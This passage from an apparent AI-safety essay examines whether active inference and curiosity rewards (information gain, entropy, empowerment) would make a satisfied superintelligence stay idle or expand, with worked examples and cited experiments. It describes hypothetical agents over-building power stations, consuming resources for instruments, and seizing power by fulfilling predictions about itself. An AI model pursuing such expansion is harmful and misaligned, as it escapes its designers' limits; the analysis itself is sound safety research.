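Suppose the heater is broken and each day's expectation becomes the next day's set point. The machine with precisions of 1 to 9 goes from 20 degrees to 11 on the first day and to 10.1 on the second, which is almost the temperature of the cold room. The stubborn machine expects 19 degrees after one day, 14.8 after a week and 10.4 after thirty days. So if the set point can be revised at all, stubbornness only delays the day when the machine stops trying to warm the room. This is Klein's dilemma again, but here the designer chooses between a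 fixed set point, which keeps the machine working at the problem, and a revisable one, which lets it give up.

People give up goals in this way too. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe a child who thinks of herself as a math whiz, finds out that she isn't very good at math, and revises her view of herself. Her goal has become more like a belief. They say the outcome depends on the agent's confidence that its own actions can bring about what it expects.

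If that is right, the most capable agents are the least likely to come to rest this way. The child gives up because she keeps failing. A superintelligence would fail less often and could usually fix the heater, which suggests that we shouldn't count on it to lower its ambitions the way people do. This is an inference from the theory and hasn't been tested on a superintelligence. A machine that could edit its own code might also lower its set point deliberately, which the seventh check covers.

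Precision is also awkward to adjust. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) separates the effects of precision and preference in simulated agents with bodily needs. Precision alters the evidence an agent receives and how it uses that evidence, while preference alters which outcomes it seeks. But adjusting either one also changed where the agents went, and so what they learned. Each adjustment improved survival on average, and making both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Strengthening a preference tended to commit an agent too heavily to one need, which helped if the agent was already failing but was harmful otherwise.

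An agent that concentrated on one need also passed through a narrower range of bodily states, and its beliefs about the states it rarely visited stayed close to its priors. A superintelligence that settled in one building might have a similar gap in its knowledge. If it initially overestimated how dangerous its neighbours were, it might never learn otherwise unless it watched them.

### Hard and soft preferences

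In the newer version of the theory, a designer has to write down the agent's preferences as probabilities. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, compared four ways of doing so. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one state, and a soft preference spreads it over several. With either kind, the designer can supply a series of intermediate goals or only the final one.

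Each agent had to get from the top left corner of a three-by-three grid to the bottom right corner. That takes four moves, and only 6 of the 256 possible four-move sequences succeed. The agents didn't know at first where each action would take them. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

With hard preferences and intermediate goals, all ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft preferences and intermediate goals, the agents took longer to learn, and some still failed occasionally late in the experiment. Without intermediate goals, agents with either kind of preference did worse, and their success rate dropped sharply at around episode 50 before recovering. Agents with soft preferences then did slightly better, reaching the goal 15 per cent of the time against 14.2 per cent for those with hard preferences. The difference and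 the world the agents were tested in are both too small to support much of a conclusion.

The drop comes from how risk is calculated. Risk compares the agent's beliefs about where an action leads, Q, with its preferences, P, by summing Q ln(Q/P) over all the squares. Suppose an agent gives its goal a preference of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. If it knows a successful four-move route, each of the first three moves adds 4.6 nats of risk because it ends on a square the agent doesn't want. The last move adds 0.08, for a total of 13.9. If the agent has no idea where another sequence of four moves leads, it gives each square a probability of one ninth, and the risk is 1.9 nats a move, or 7.6 in all. This lower risk gives the agent a reason to abandon a route that works for one it knows nothing about.

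Torresan and colleagues describe this as an implicit drive to explore, on top of the explicit reward for information in the agent's objective. Intermediate goals remove this drive, because each step of the known route is then itself a goal. But agents with intermediate goals also learn less. They settled on one route, while agents without them eventually found all six and so might cope better if something blocked the way.

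The episodes were too short to show whether any of these agents would stay at its goal, since each ended about when a successful agent arrived. For the agent with a hard preference, the formula gives a total risk of 0.33 nats for four more steps in the corner, against 7.6 for wandering into the unknown, so on this measure the agent would stay.

Soft preferences are less reassuring than they sound, because they can favour a gamble over staying put. Suppose a machine has a preference of 0.7 for being in its garage and 0.3 for being on the road. If it is certain to stay in the garage, its risk is −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats. If it takes a 30 per cent chance of ending up on the road, its beliefs about where it will be match its preferences exactly, and its risk is zero. With a hard preference of 0.99 for the garage, staying has a risk of 0.01 nats and the same gamble has a risk of 0.78.

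A soft preference can therefore give an agent a reason to go out some of the time. If it had to choose between certainly staying and certainly leaving, it would still stay, because the road has a risk of 1.2 nats. But designers who soften an AI's preferences to make it milder could instead make it less likely to stay put.

### Preferences learned from experience

Designers could also leave the preferences blank and let the agent learn them. *Active inference* (2019), which compares active inference with reinforcement learning, describes a simulation in which an agent began without clear preferences and learned them from what it observed. After five trials it was going straight to a hole, which an ordinary player would try to avoid. By the paper's standard, this counts as success because the agent had learned a consistent way of behaving and kept to it.

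Junker and colleagues criticise a later model of the same kind by imagining an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. The agent orders at random, notices that it has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and begins to order it more. Eventually it concludes that it likes spaghetti and eats nothing else for the rest of its life. They think this poorly describes how people learn what they like, since one bite is often enough to tell. They also point out that an agent whose beliefs and preferences both follow the same evidence will come to want whatever it expects. It will then lose the separation between beliefs and preferences that let it lock the door against a burglar.

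Having a machine learn its preferences from early experience has some appeal as a way to make it quiet. A machine that was first kept in an uneventful garage would come to prefer uneventful garages. But the same process would make a machine that was kept busy prefer being busy, and companies train AI systems by giving them work to do.

Language models learn much of what they know from human writing, which underrepresents rest. People sleep for about a third of their lives but write far more about journeys, quarrels, business deals and wars. An agent that took its priors from this writing would probably expect a life even busier than the average human one, and might find a well-supplied building as dull as Sun and Firestone think a person would find a dark room. This is an inference, not an experimental result.

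Whether the agent would stay quiet also depends on whether its predictions become its preferences. A language model can predict the next line of an explorer's diary without wanting to explore, just as Junker and colleagues' agent can expect blue while preferring red. Human writing includes many stories in which an intelligent machine seizes power. An agent that keeps its beliefs and preferences separate would treat these stories only as information about what people imagine, but an agent that acts to make its predictions about itself come true could take them as a reason to seize power.

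Even an agent with a cave animal's priors might go out if it expected to learn something useful, as Seth and colleagues argued in their reply about long-run curiosity.

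## Check whether the agent's objective rewards information

Seth and colleagues explain why an agent that minimises surprise would leave a dark room. Going out raises its prediction error for a while, but the agent needs to learn how the world works to keep its error low over a long period. Similarly, people who move to a new town often spend the first few weekends getting lost, but afterwards the town surprises them less for years. If curiosity really does follow from minimising surprise, a superintelligence that minimised surprise would be curious however comfortable its surroundings were.

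Sun and Firestone objected that nobody had specified the period, which could be a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. The choice changes the prediction. Suppose exploring the town adds 5 nats of surprise this week and reduces it by 0.1 nats in every later week. The reductions take fifty weeks to offset the initial increase, so an agent stays in if it plans a month ahead and goes out if it plans ten years ahead.

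They also gave examples of things people do that have little predictive use. People replay a favourite song they know by heart, and a terminally ill patient may take an exciting trip with little time left to use anything they learn from it. Seth and colleagues had already conceded that their approach might not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They didn't count this as a failure because they regard the free-energy principle as a framework for producing testable hypotheses, not a hypothesis itself.

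Engineers who build a planner can look up how far ahead it plans. The reply's mathematical claim, that the terms that make an agent explore "arise naturally" when it minimises free energy over time, is harder to check. Three of the reply's four authors also wrote a paper that undercuts this claim.

### Free energy before and after looking

Variational free energy, the quantity that gives the free-energy principle its name, scores an agent's beliefs in the light of an observation. Let x be a hidden state of the world, o an observation, Q(x) the agent's belief about x, and p(o, x) the probability that its model gives to the state and the observation together. Then

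F = average of [ln Q(x) − ln p(o, x)]

where the average weights each state by Q(x).

An agent's free energy equals its surprisal only when its beliefs are the ones Bayes' rule gives under its model. Suppose a machine in its garage gives even odds to a cat being behind the door, and then hears scratching. Under its model, scratching has a probability of 0.8 if there is a cat and 0.2 if there isn't, so its overall probability is 0.5 and its surprisal is 0.69 nats. If the machine follows Bayes' rule and raises its belief in the cat to 0.8, its free energy is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1), which is also 0.69. If it ignores the noise and keeps its belief at 0.5, its free energy is 0.92.

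Free energy is also the sum of complexity, which is how far the belief has moved from the prior, and inaccuracy, which is how badly the belief accounts for the observation. When the machine believes in the cat, complexity is 0.19 nats and inaccuracy is 0.50 nats. Variational free energy therefore penalizes a change of mind, but the agent still changes its mind because the new belief explains the noise better.

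An agent that is planning hasn't made the observation yet, so it has to average over what it expects to observe. The expected free energy of a plan is

G = average of [ln Q(x) − ln P(o, x)]

Here Q(x) is what the agent believes about the plan's outcome before it looks. The capital P marks a version of the model that leans towards what the agent prefers. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, derive the information term as follows:

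1. Write P(o, x) as P(o) × Q(x|o). P(o) is how strongly the agent prefers the observation, and Q(x|o) is what it would believe after making it. This step assumes that the agent draws the right conclusions from what it sees.
2. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so G = average of [ln Q(x) − ln P(o) − ln Q(x|o)].
3. Regroup the terms to get G = average of [−ln P(o)] − average of [ln Q(x|o) − ln Q(x)].

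The average of −ln P(o) is the plan's preference cost, which is low when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. The other average is the information gain, which is how far the agent expects the observation to move its beliefs. Information gain is never negative and is subtracted in G, so the agent can lower G by learning something.

Suppose the machine hasn't heard any scratching and still gives even odds that the cat is there. If it opens the door it will know for certain, so the information gain is ln 1 − ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats. Opening the door has a preference penalty of 0.2 nats, because it lets in a little dust, and staying put has a penalty of 0.01, both measured from the same baseline. Opening the door scores 0.2 − 0.69, or −0.49, and staying put scores 0.01. Lower is better, so the machine opens the door.

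An agent with this objective would leave even Sun and Firestone's Homeostatic Room. The drip and the thermostat can fully satisfy the agent's preferences, but it can still improve its score by finding out what is outside.

### The same formula with a different belief

The usual argument for G is that an agent which minimises free energy must expect to go on doing so, and will therefore choose the plan that leads to the least free energy in the future. Millidge and colleagues question whether G is that free energy. Variational free energy uses the belief that the agent holds once it has the observation, but G uses the belief from before. If the formula keeps the later belief, it becomes what they call the free energy of the future:

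average of [ln Q(x|o) − ln P(o, x)]

This quantity also splits into a preference cost and an information gain, but here the information gain has a plus sign. An agent that minimised the whole quantity would try to get what it prefers while exploring as little as possible. The ordinary formula likewise treats a change of mind as a cost.

In the garage, reversing the sign gives looking a score of 0.2 + 0.69, or 0.89. Staying still scores 0.01, so the machine stays.

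This sum is a simplification, because the two splits measure preference differently. In the free energy of the future, the preference cost depends on how likely each observation is in a given state, as well as on how much the agent likes it. Millidge and colleagues prove that the two objectives differ by exactly one information gain, whereas reversing the sign changes the score by two information gains. If the machine's preferences stay the same as in the first calculation, the free energy of the future for looking is −0.49 + 0.69, or 0.2. The machine still stays, but because it is indifferent to information rather than because it avoids it. The difference would matter if opening the door let in no dust and had a preference cost of zero. An indifferent machine would then look, because 0 is less than the 0.01 for staying, while one that avoided information would still refuse, because its score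 for looking would be 0.69.

Millidge and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that minimising G minimises surprise. Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprisal, but G is normally a lower bound on the surprisal the agent expects, measured against its preferences. In the first calculation, the expected surprisal is 0.2 nats and G is −0.49. The machine could lower G further by finding a door with more information behind it, without lowering the expected surprisal.

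They conclude that the information term is in G "by construction". They don't object to using G, and they allow that the original continuous-time version of the theory might supply a justification that the step-by-step version lacks. But they would prefer an objective with a clearer origin, and they propose the free energy of the expected future. This measures how far the future the agent predicts is from the future it wants, by averaging ln(Q/P) over states and observations together. It contains the same information term as G, with the same minus sign, and it reduces to ordinary variational free energy for an observation the agent has already made.

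An agent that minimized the free energy of the expected future instead would probably be more restless, because it would seek variety as well as information. Suppose the agent likes a lamp equally well on and off, and knows that one lamp is always on while another flickers at random. It has nothing to learn from either, and G is 0.69 for both. The free energy of the expected future is 0.69 for the steady lamp but zero for the flickering one, because the flickering lamp is on half the time and off half the time, which matches the agent's preferences.

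### Attempts to derive the information term

In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) say that expected free energy can be justified from first principles, using the statistical physics of systems that keep themselves in a steady state. Millidge and colleagues mention a justification of this kind, but reply that it only moves the question to why an agent should minimise the physical quantity the justification starts from.

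Friston and colleagues state that the term makes an agent seek information beyond what its task requires. This goes further than the argument about long-run surprise. If the machine in the garage knew that it would be switched off a second after opening the door, it could not use what it learned to predict anything later, so the long-run argument would give it no reason to look. Looking would still score −0.49 under the formula. The formula therefore answers Sun and Firestone's terminally ill traveller better than the argument offered in support of it does.

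Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, examined how other researchers derive G and found that the standard formula is not the expected value of any variational free energy. The usual derivation relies on two approximations. One is that an observation leaves the agent's beliefs about the hidden state unchanged, and the other is the substitution in step 1 above. Together, they make states and observations independent, so the information gain is zero. In the garage, the machine would open the door, see a cat and still think it equally likely that there was no cat. Yet the resulting formula rewards the agent for looking. Kenny adds that several surveys and tutorials avoid this problem by adopting the formula as a definition.

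Without either approximation, the expected free energy increases with the entropy of the coming observations. Opening a door with two equally likely sights behind it would add 0.69 nats, so this calculation doesn't favour curiosity either. Kenny proposes that an agent should instead minimise a single divergence between its predictions and its model, for both perception and action. This tends to raise information gain, especially when the agent is too unsure of its situation to do anything else useful. But it doesn't always do so, because the agent can sometimes lower the divergence more by making its observations match what its model expects.

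*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) derives G from variational free energy by adding "epistemic priors" to the agent's model, while leaving the objective unchanged. These priors make the agent expect to choose plans that could lead to many different states, to reach states that give clear observations, and to make observations from which it can learn how its world works. With these priors, variational free energy equals expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to agents that have to learn more of their model as they go.

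The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that curiosity follows from free energy alone. The agent explores because its designers gave it the expectation that it would. The second reply to the dark room objection is therefore, in effect, a case of the first, in which agents leave the room because of their priors.

*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) isolates the effect of these priors with an experiment in a simulated maze. The maze has five places in a ring, and the agent knows only that a prize is in one of two particular places. A cue reveals which, but visiting it takes a turn. An adjustable setting controls how often the agent's moves work, and any failed move drops the agent into a safe spot it can't leave, worth 0.33 points. At the highest setting, ending at the prize earns 1 point and ending anywhere else in the ring loses 1.

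The table compares three objectives over 100 episodes each. The agents used the same planning procedure and could represent the same plans.

| Objective | Visited the cue | Reached the prize | Ended in the safe spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy with preferences only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The same, corrected for over-optimism about chance | 0% | 44% | 0% |
| Free energy with epistemic priors | 100% | 98% | 0% |

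The agent with only preferences settled in the safe spot every time, which is roughly the maze's equivalent of a dark room. Correcting for over-optimism (planning as though random events will turn out well) made the agent try for the prize, but without the cue it did little better than guessing. Only the epistemic priors led an agent to the cue.

In another test, Nuijten and de Vries kept the epistemic priors but stopped the agent from planning later moves that depended on what it found. The agent still visited the cue in every episode, but reached the prize in only 1 per cent of them. A reward for information can keep an agent seeking it even when the agent can't make good use of what it learns.

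The maze leaves open whether an agent without these priors would ever look at a cue. Gershman (2019) points out in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* that an agent planning several steps ahead may seek information merely because it helps to secure a goal. The sixth check covers this case.

### When every outcome is equally good

An earlier defence of the free-energy principle gives a satisfied agent a different reason to move. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, define the value of a plan as minus its risk, the gap between likely and desired outcomes that the previous check measured. Let Q(s) be the probability that the plan ends in outcome s, and let P(s) be the agent's preference for that outcome. Then

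value = −Σ Q(s) ln[Q(s)/P(s)] = −Σ Q(s) ln Q(s) + Σ Q(s) ln P(s)

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the outcomes, which is high when the plan could end in many ways. The second is expected utility, if an outcome's utility is the logarithm of the agent's preference for it. Higher values are better here, unlike with G.

Suppose a machine can end up in any of four rooms and likes them equally, so that each has a preference of 0.25 and a utility of −1.39. Expected utility is then −1.39 whatever the machine does. If it stays where it is, the entropy is zero and the plan's value is −1.39. If it is equally likely to end up in any of the rooms, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, and the plan's value is zero. The machine wanders because the plans differ only in entropy.

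If the agent has a preference of 0.97 for its own room and 0.01 for each of the other three, staying has a value of −0.03 and wandering equally among all four has a value of about −2.1. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that people want more variety in chocolate bars than in cars because the bars differ less in how much people like them, so entropy has more influence on the choice.

Entropy differs from information gain. A machine that knew the four rooms completely would learn nothing from another visit, but it would still get the full 1.39 nats for spreading its visits among them. Information gain shrinks as an agent learns (the next check estimates how fast), but the reward for entropy would last as long as the machine liked the rooms equally.

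This could be a serious problem for an agent with a capped score. If one power station is enough, an ordinary agent with the cap min(x, 1) has no reason to build three more. But if its designers convert the score into preferences and use the formula above, the agent will value a plan that is equally likely to produce one, two, three or four power stations. It would then build more than it needs three times out of four.

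A set point helps only if the penalty for excess is large enough. With the score −(x − 1)², where x is the number of power stations, two power stations lose 1 point, three lose 4 and four lose 9. The plan that best matches these preferences ends with one power station 72 per cent of the time and two 27 per cent. If the designers multiply the penalties by ten, the chance of ending with two falls to about one in 22,000.

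However, the formula may reward less wandering than it seems to. It rewards uncertainty about where a plan will end, and the machine could create this by picking a room at random once, going there and staying. It would keep moving only if it made a new plan after each arrival. If it could choose only plans with certain outcomes, all of them would have zero entropy and the four rooms would tie.

A satiable goal doesn't bring the entropy term with it either. Schwartenbeck and colleagues contrast their approach with classical decision theory, in which agents maximise expected utility. In that theory, a designer who wanted exploration for its own sake would have to add it. A satisfied classical agent is indifferent between staying and leaving, so it has no reason to leave, though it doesn't want to stay either.

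### Curiosity as a design choice

Rewarding information for its own sake is therefore a design choice. The two free energies that most directly extend the ordinary formula into the future don't reward information, and the versions that do get the reward from a definition or an added prior. Agents without this reward are also not unusual. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) describes it as an especially clear difference between active inference and the standard way of describing decisions with incomplete information.

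Designers who want some curiosity can limit it by strengthening the agent's other preferences. If they multiplied the preference terms in the garage example by four, looking would score 0.8 − 0.69, or 0.11, and staying would score 0.04. The lower score wins, so the machine would stay. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) covers the extreme case, in which the preferences are strengthened without limit. If the agent also knows how its actions change the world and draws exact conclusions from what it sees, minimising expected free energy maximises reward. With the standard method, this holds only when the agent plans one step ahead. For longer plans, it requires the more elaborate method of Friston and colleagues.

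This remedy doesn't work on ties. If an agent is equally happy with one power station and four, multiplying its preferences leaves it equally happy with both, and the smallest amount of information can decide its choice. An agent with a capped goal and a reward for information is therefore unlikely to stay quiet, because once it reaches the cap, only the reward for information is left to guide what it does.

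Even a strong preference for staying at home may be weaker than it looks. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) describes preferences as constraints on information seeking, but a preference prevents information seeking only when it outweighs the value of the information. Suppose a machine has a preference of 0.99 for its garage and 0.01 for the road. The road then scores 4.6 nats lower than the garage, while the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds is worth 0.69 nats. Seven such answers are worth 4.85 nats, enough to make the machine go out. A person might need a morning to learn seven unrelated facts about the neighbourhood, but a superintelligence with good cameras could learn them at a glance.

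Developers may also build an AI that values information without meaning to. The designers of a small active inference agent write down its objective, so they can read the sign of the information term directly. But the developers of a large neural network choose what to reward in training, and the network might learn to value discovery because discoveries often came before reward. A company that wanted an AI to do scientific research might even consider this a success.

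For a network like that, the developers have to test its behaviour. They could offer the AI a fact that it can't use for any of its goals, in exchange for a small amount of something it values, and see whether it accepts. The fact has to be useless to the AI, because an agent with no curiosity would still make the trade if it expected to need the fact later.

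## Estimate whether its curiosity will run out

A machine whose objective rewards information has a reason to leave its garage. But if its curiosity wears off, it might return once it has learned what there is to learn nearby.

Whether an agent's curiosity runs out depends on what earns the reward. Designers can reward an agent for failing to predict what happens next, for learning something, or for having many different outcomes within reach. An agent in an unfamiliar place would behave much the same way in all three cases, but its behavior would differ once it knew the place well.

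### The noisy television

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) traces the reward for prediction error to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 1991. This reward sends an agent wherever its model predicts badly, which is often where it has most to learn. But if a television in the room is showing static, the agent can never learn to predict the next frame, so the error never falls and the agent has no reason to stop watching.

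Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, using a simulated maze of nine rooms. An agent rewarded only for reaching the last room never found it. When agents were also rewarded for prediction error, they typically learned to get there every time. Burda and colleagues then added a television and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents still reached the last room consistently if the experiment ran for long enough.

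*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that some designers had tried an earlier remedy, measuring prediction error only on things the agent could affect. This lets an agent ignore leaves blowing in the wind, but it fails when the agent has a remote control, because the agent can then affect the television.

A better model wouldn't make its curiosity run out either. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent with a perfect model still earns an average reward equal to the entropy of what happens next, so it will look for the most random thing it can find. A superintelligence would find fewer things random than we do, but it could always build a random number generator.

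This kind of curiosity never ends, but it might be fairly harmless, because an agent watching static is quiet. If its camera has a million pixels and each is black or white at random, the agent earns about 693,000 nats a frame. A second television would add nothing because the first already fills the picture. The agent becomes a problem if it can fit a bigger camera, since more pixels would earn it more nats.

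### What one more toss is worth

Schmidhuber soon proposed rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions instead of error. Information gain has a similar effect, and Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, write it as a difference between two entropies:

information gain = entropy of the next observation − average entropy it would have if the agent knew how the world works

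The second term is the part of the agent's uncertainty that learning cannot remove. For static, the two terms are equal, so the information gain is zero.

Suppose the machine finds a coin and considers every bias equally likely. Its uncertainty about the first toss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If it knew the bias, its uncertainty would be 0.5 nats on average, so it expects to learn 0.19 nats about the bias from the first toss.

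Later tosses are worth less. After n tosses, with a proportion p of heads, the variance of the machine's belief about the bias is about p(1 − p)/n. The entropy of a toss, plotted against the bias, is a curve that bends downwards with a curvature of 1/[p(1 − p)]. Averaging over the machine's remaining uncertainty lowers the entropy by half the variance times the curvature:

½ × p(1 − p)/n × 1/[p(1 − p)] = 1/(2n)

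The coin's bias cancels out of the calculation, so after n tosses, the next one yields on average about 1/(2n) nats of information for almost any coin. If a toss is worth the machine's effort only when it yields at least 0.001 nats, the machine stops after about 500 tosses.

After 500 tosses, the agent has learned about 2.7 nats, averaged over all the biases the coin might have had. After a million, it would have learned only about 6.5. An agent rewarded for prediction error would instead collect around 250 nats in the first 500 tosses and 500,000 in a million.

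The stopping point depends on the resources each toss takes. If the machine becomes so capable that a toss takes a thousandth of the resources, it stops near n = 500,000. The stopping point also depends on how quickly the reward for exploring shrinks. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes one exploration bonus that shrinks as 1/n and another that typically shrinks as 1/√n. If both start at 1, the first falls to 0.001 after a thousand visits and the second after a million.

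The machine can also expect to gain only a limited amount of information from some questions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines information gain as the entropy of the agent's beliefs before an observation minus the entropy afterwards. If the machine wants to know which of a thousand equally promising paints lasts longest, its initial uncertainty is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, and it can't expect to gain more than that. If it gains an average of 0.001 nats per test, it should expect to run at most 6,900 tests.

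*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves more generally that a class of information rewards falls to zero once an agent is sufficiently certain how its environment works. The agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) sets out on "expeditions" with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain from them, so it makes fewer of them as there is less left to learn.

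Curiosity can also end too soon. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) proves that an active inference agent's beliefs converge on the truth if its initial uncertainty is finite and it gives information enough weight relative to what it expects to lose by looking. With less weight, the proof no longer applies, and the agent might stop looking while it still holds a false belief about its neighbours.

### Evidence from noisy mazes and pictures

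Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, compared prediction error with a form of information gain in simulated mazes. They trained 360 agents on each of six combinations of rewards. In one maze, a nearby exit gave 1 point, while a more distant exit behind an obstacle was equally likely to give 0 or 10. In some runs, the walls near the worse exit changed colour at random on every step.

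The changing walls made agents with a reward for prediction error significantly less likely to choose the better exit. Some just circled by the walls. Agents with a reward for how much an observation changed their beliefs did no worse than they had with plain walls. Tinker, Doya and Tani later pointed out in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) that action and learning have opposite effects on this reward, because the agent seeks observations that will change its beliefs while its model learns to make those changes smaller.

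*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) measured how long a reward for learning lasts, using pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to the same picture, while a picture of a 1 led to a random picture of a digit from 2 to 9. The paper's reward, which compares the model's current error with the error expected before its last update, fell to zero for both after about 150 steps. A reward that tries to subtract the noise from prediction error took about 400 steps, and a reward for unfamiliar-looking pictures stayed higher for the random digits.

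These results support the theory, but the agents and their worlds are tiny, and larger systems have to approximate information gain. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) describes learning progress as an abstract target and all the usual measures of it as proxies, so a proof about exact information gain may not hold for the reward that developers use.

### Variety and open options

An agent can also earn reward for varied experience, like the machine in the previous check that wandered among four rooms it valued equally. A fifth room would raise the entropy of its location from 1.39 nats to 1.61. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), noise distracts agents that seek entropy but not agents that seek information.

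Empowerment is a reward for having options. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the most information an agent's actions could carry about its future states. If the machine can choose with certainty which of four places to be in tomorrow, its empowerment is 1.39 nats. With eight places it is 2.08, and each further doubling adds 0.69. The machine gets this reward without visiting any of the places, and knowing them all perfectly doesn't reduce it.

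A reward for having more options has no natural end, and it is the most worrying of those considered here. The machine in front of the television could reach a limit by filling its camera's view with the screen, but a machine rewarded for its options gains from every new key, vehicle and power station, so it has a direct reason to expand.

### New coins, changing coins and large instruments

Information gain is the most likely of these rewards to run out, but the coin calculation assumes there is only one coin. Five hundred tosses of a new coin would gain the machine 2.7 nats on average, less 0.5 for making the tosses. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 2.2 nats for each new coin.

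Hou and colleagues saw something similar when they tested their agent on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent's reward for learning gradually declined as it ran out of new places to explore. After about 20 million steps it entered a region it had never seen, and the reward shot up again. Someone who had watched only the decline might have concluded that the agent had nearly finished exploring.

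A superintelligence could also create new things to learn about. If it built a mint that gave each coin a random bias, it could gain 2.2 nats by learning the bias of each coin, minus the resources used to make it, even though the coins would be useless. So an agent rewarded for learning has no reason to keep watching static, but it could still pursue trivia.

A different problem is that the machine may never stop gathering data if the world keeps changing. Suppose the coin slowly wears down, so that only the last hundred tosses are a good guide to its present bias. Then n is effectively stuck at 100, and the next toss is always worth about 0.005 nats. That is five times the level at which the machine would stop, so it keeps tossing forever. People, markets and the weather all change, so an agent that wanted an up-to-date model of them would have to keep watching.

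Watching may be harmless, but some questions can only be answered with large instruments. Suppose the machine is considering a thousand equally likely theories of physics, and a particle accelerator would tell it which is right. The answer would give it 6.9 nats of information. If its goal subtracts 0.001 nats for each tonne of material it uses, it will use up to 6,900 tonnes. If it learns to gather material in a way that reduces this penalty a thousandfold, it will use up to 6.9 million tonnes. Its curiosity about physics would end in either case, but it might need to expand a great deal first.

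An agent that had reached the cap on its goal might see no downside to building the accelerator, so it could build it to gain even a tiny amount of information.

### A reward that explores and then settles

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, propose a reward that is meant to make an agent explore first and prefer predictability later:

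reward = information gain − λ × uncertainty that learning can't remove

λ sets how heavily the agent's score penalises noise. Suppose λ is 0.1. The first toss of an unknown coin scores 0.19 − 0.05, or 0.14, so the agent tosses it. If heads and tails come up equally often, the score turns negative after about six tosses and the agent stops, even if tossing uses no resources. Given two coins it already understands, the agent would prefer to toss neither, but if it had to choose, it would toss one that lands heads 99 per cent of the time, which scores −0.006, rather than a fair one, which scores −0.07.

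With λ at 0.5, the first toss would score −0.06, so the machine would never learn anything about the coin. A large enough penalty on noise therefore keeps the machine from exploring at all.

Furutanpey and Dustdar tested an agent called PRIME in two simulated worlds, each a 10-by-10 grid with 100 steps per episode. In Butterflies, six butterflies move at random, and the agent catches one by landing on its square. In Maze, only the agent moves, and a flag is at the end of a winding corridor. PRIME received no reward for catching butterflies or reaching the flag, and it used the same settings in both worlds. The table gives averages over 15 runs.

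| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 2.29 | 0% |
| Minimises surprise | 2.71 | 1% |
| Seeks disagreement among its models | 1.72 | 100% |
| Seeks prediction error | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task itself | 4.11 | 93% |

PRIME did reasonably well in both worlds, while the agent that minimised surprise almost never reached the flag. However, an agent that sought a form of prediction error also did well in both, and it beat PRIME in Maze. Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that their worlds don't test whether PRIME can resist noise. Butterflies disappear when the agent catches them, so there is no equivalent of a television that stays on. The researchers also left the butterflies' positions out of the count PRIME used to judge novelty, so PRIME didn't have to discover that their movements were unlearnable.

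The later part of the Maze experiment is more relevant to a satisfied machine. By the last 20 episodes, PRIME's success rate had fallen from its peak of 79 per cent to 4 per cent. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected this once the maze held nothing new. But every agent with a curiosity or surprise reward declined late in training, including those with no penalty for noise, so the decline is better evidence that curiosity wears off than that the penalty works. In the last fifth of training, PRIME's choice of action still depended on where it was, so it hadn't simply frozen.

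According to one of Furutanpey and Dustdar's propositions, the reward for novelty eventually vanishes, leaving only the preference for predictable outcomes. They assume that the agent covers the relevant situations, that its networks can represent the right answer, and that the networks converge on it. They say they have not established this convergence. Another proposition, that the agent's estimate of its reward approaches the true value, needs further assumptions about how smoothly the world varies and how the agent collects its data. The assumptions about data and networks are only approximately true of the neural networks they used.

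Even if the propositions hold for a superintelligence, a preference for predictable outcomes could lead it either to stay at home or to control whatever might surprise it.

### Agents that switch between seeking and avoiding surprise

Hugessen and colleagues describe two earlier designs that switched between a reward for seeking surprise and a reward for avoiding it. One set a surprise-seeking player against a surprise-avoiding one, and the other alternated between the two aims on a fixed schedule. Their own agent chooses an aim at the start of each episode, based on which has changed entropy more in the past. They measure this change by comparing the entropy of the situations the agent meets with the entropy that random behaviour would produce. If random behaviour gives 10 nats, seeking surprise gives 11 and avoiding it gives 6, the agent learns to avoid surprise, because a 40 per cent change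 is larger than a 10 per cent one.

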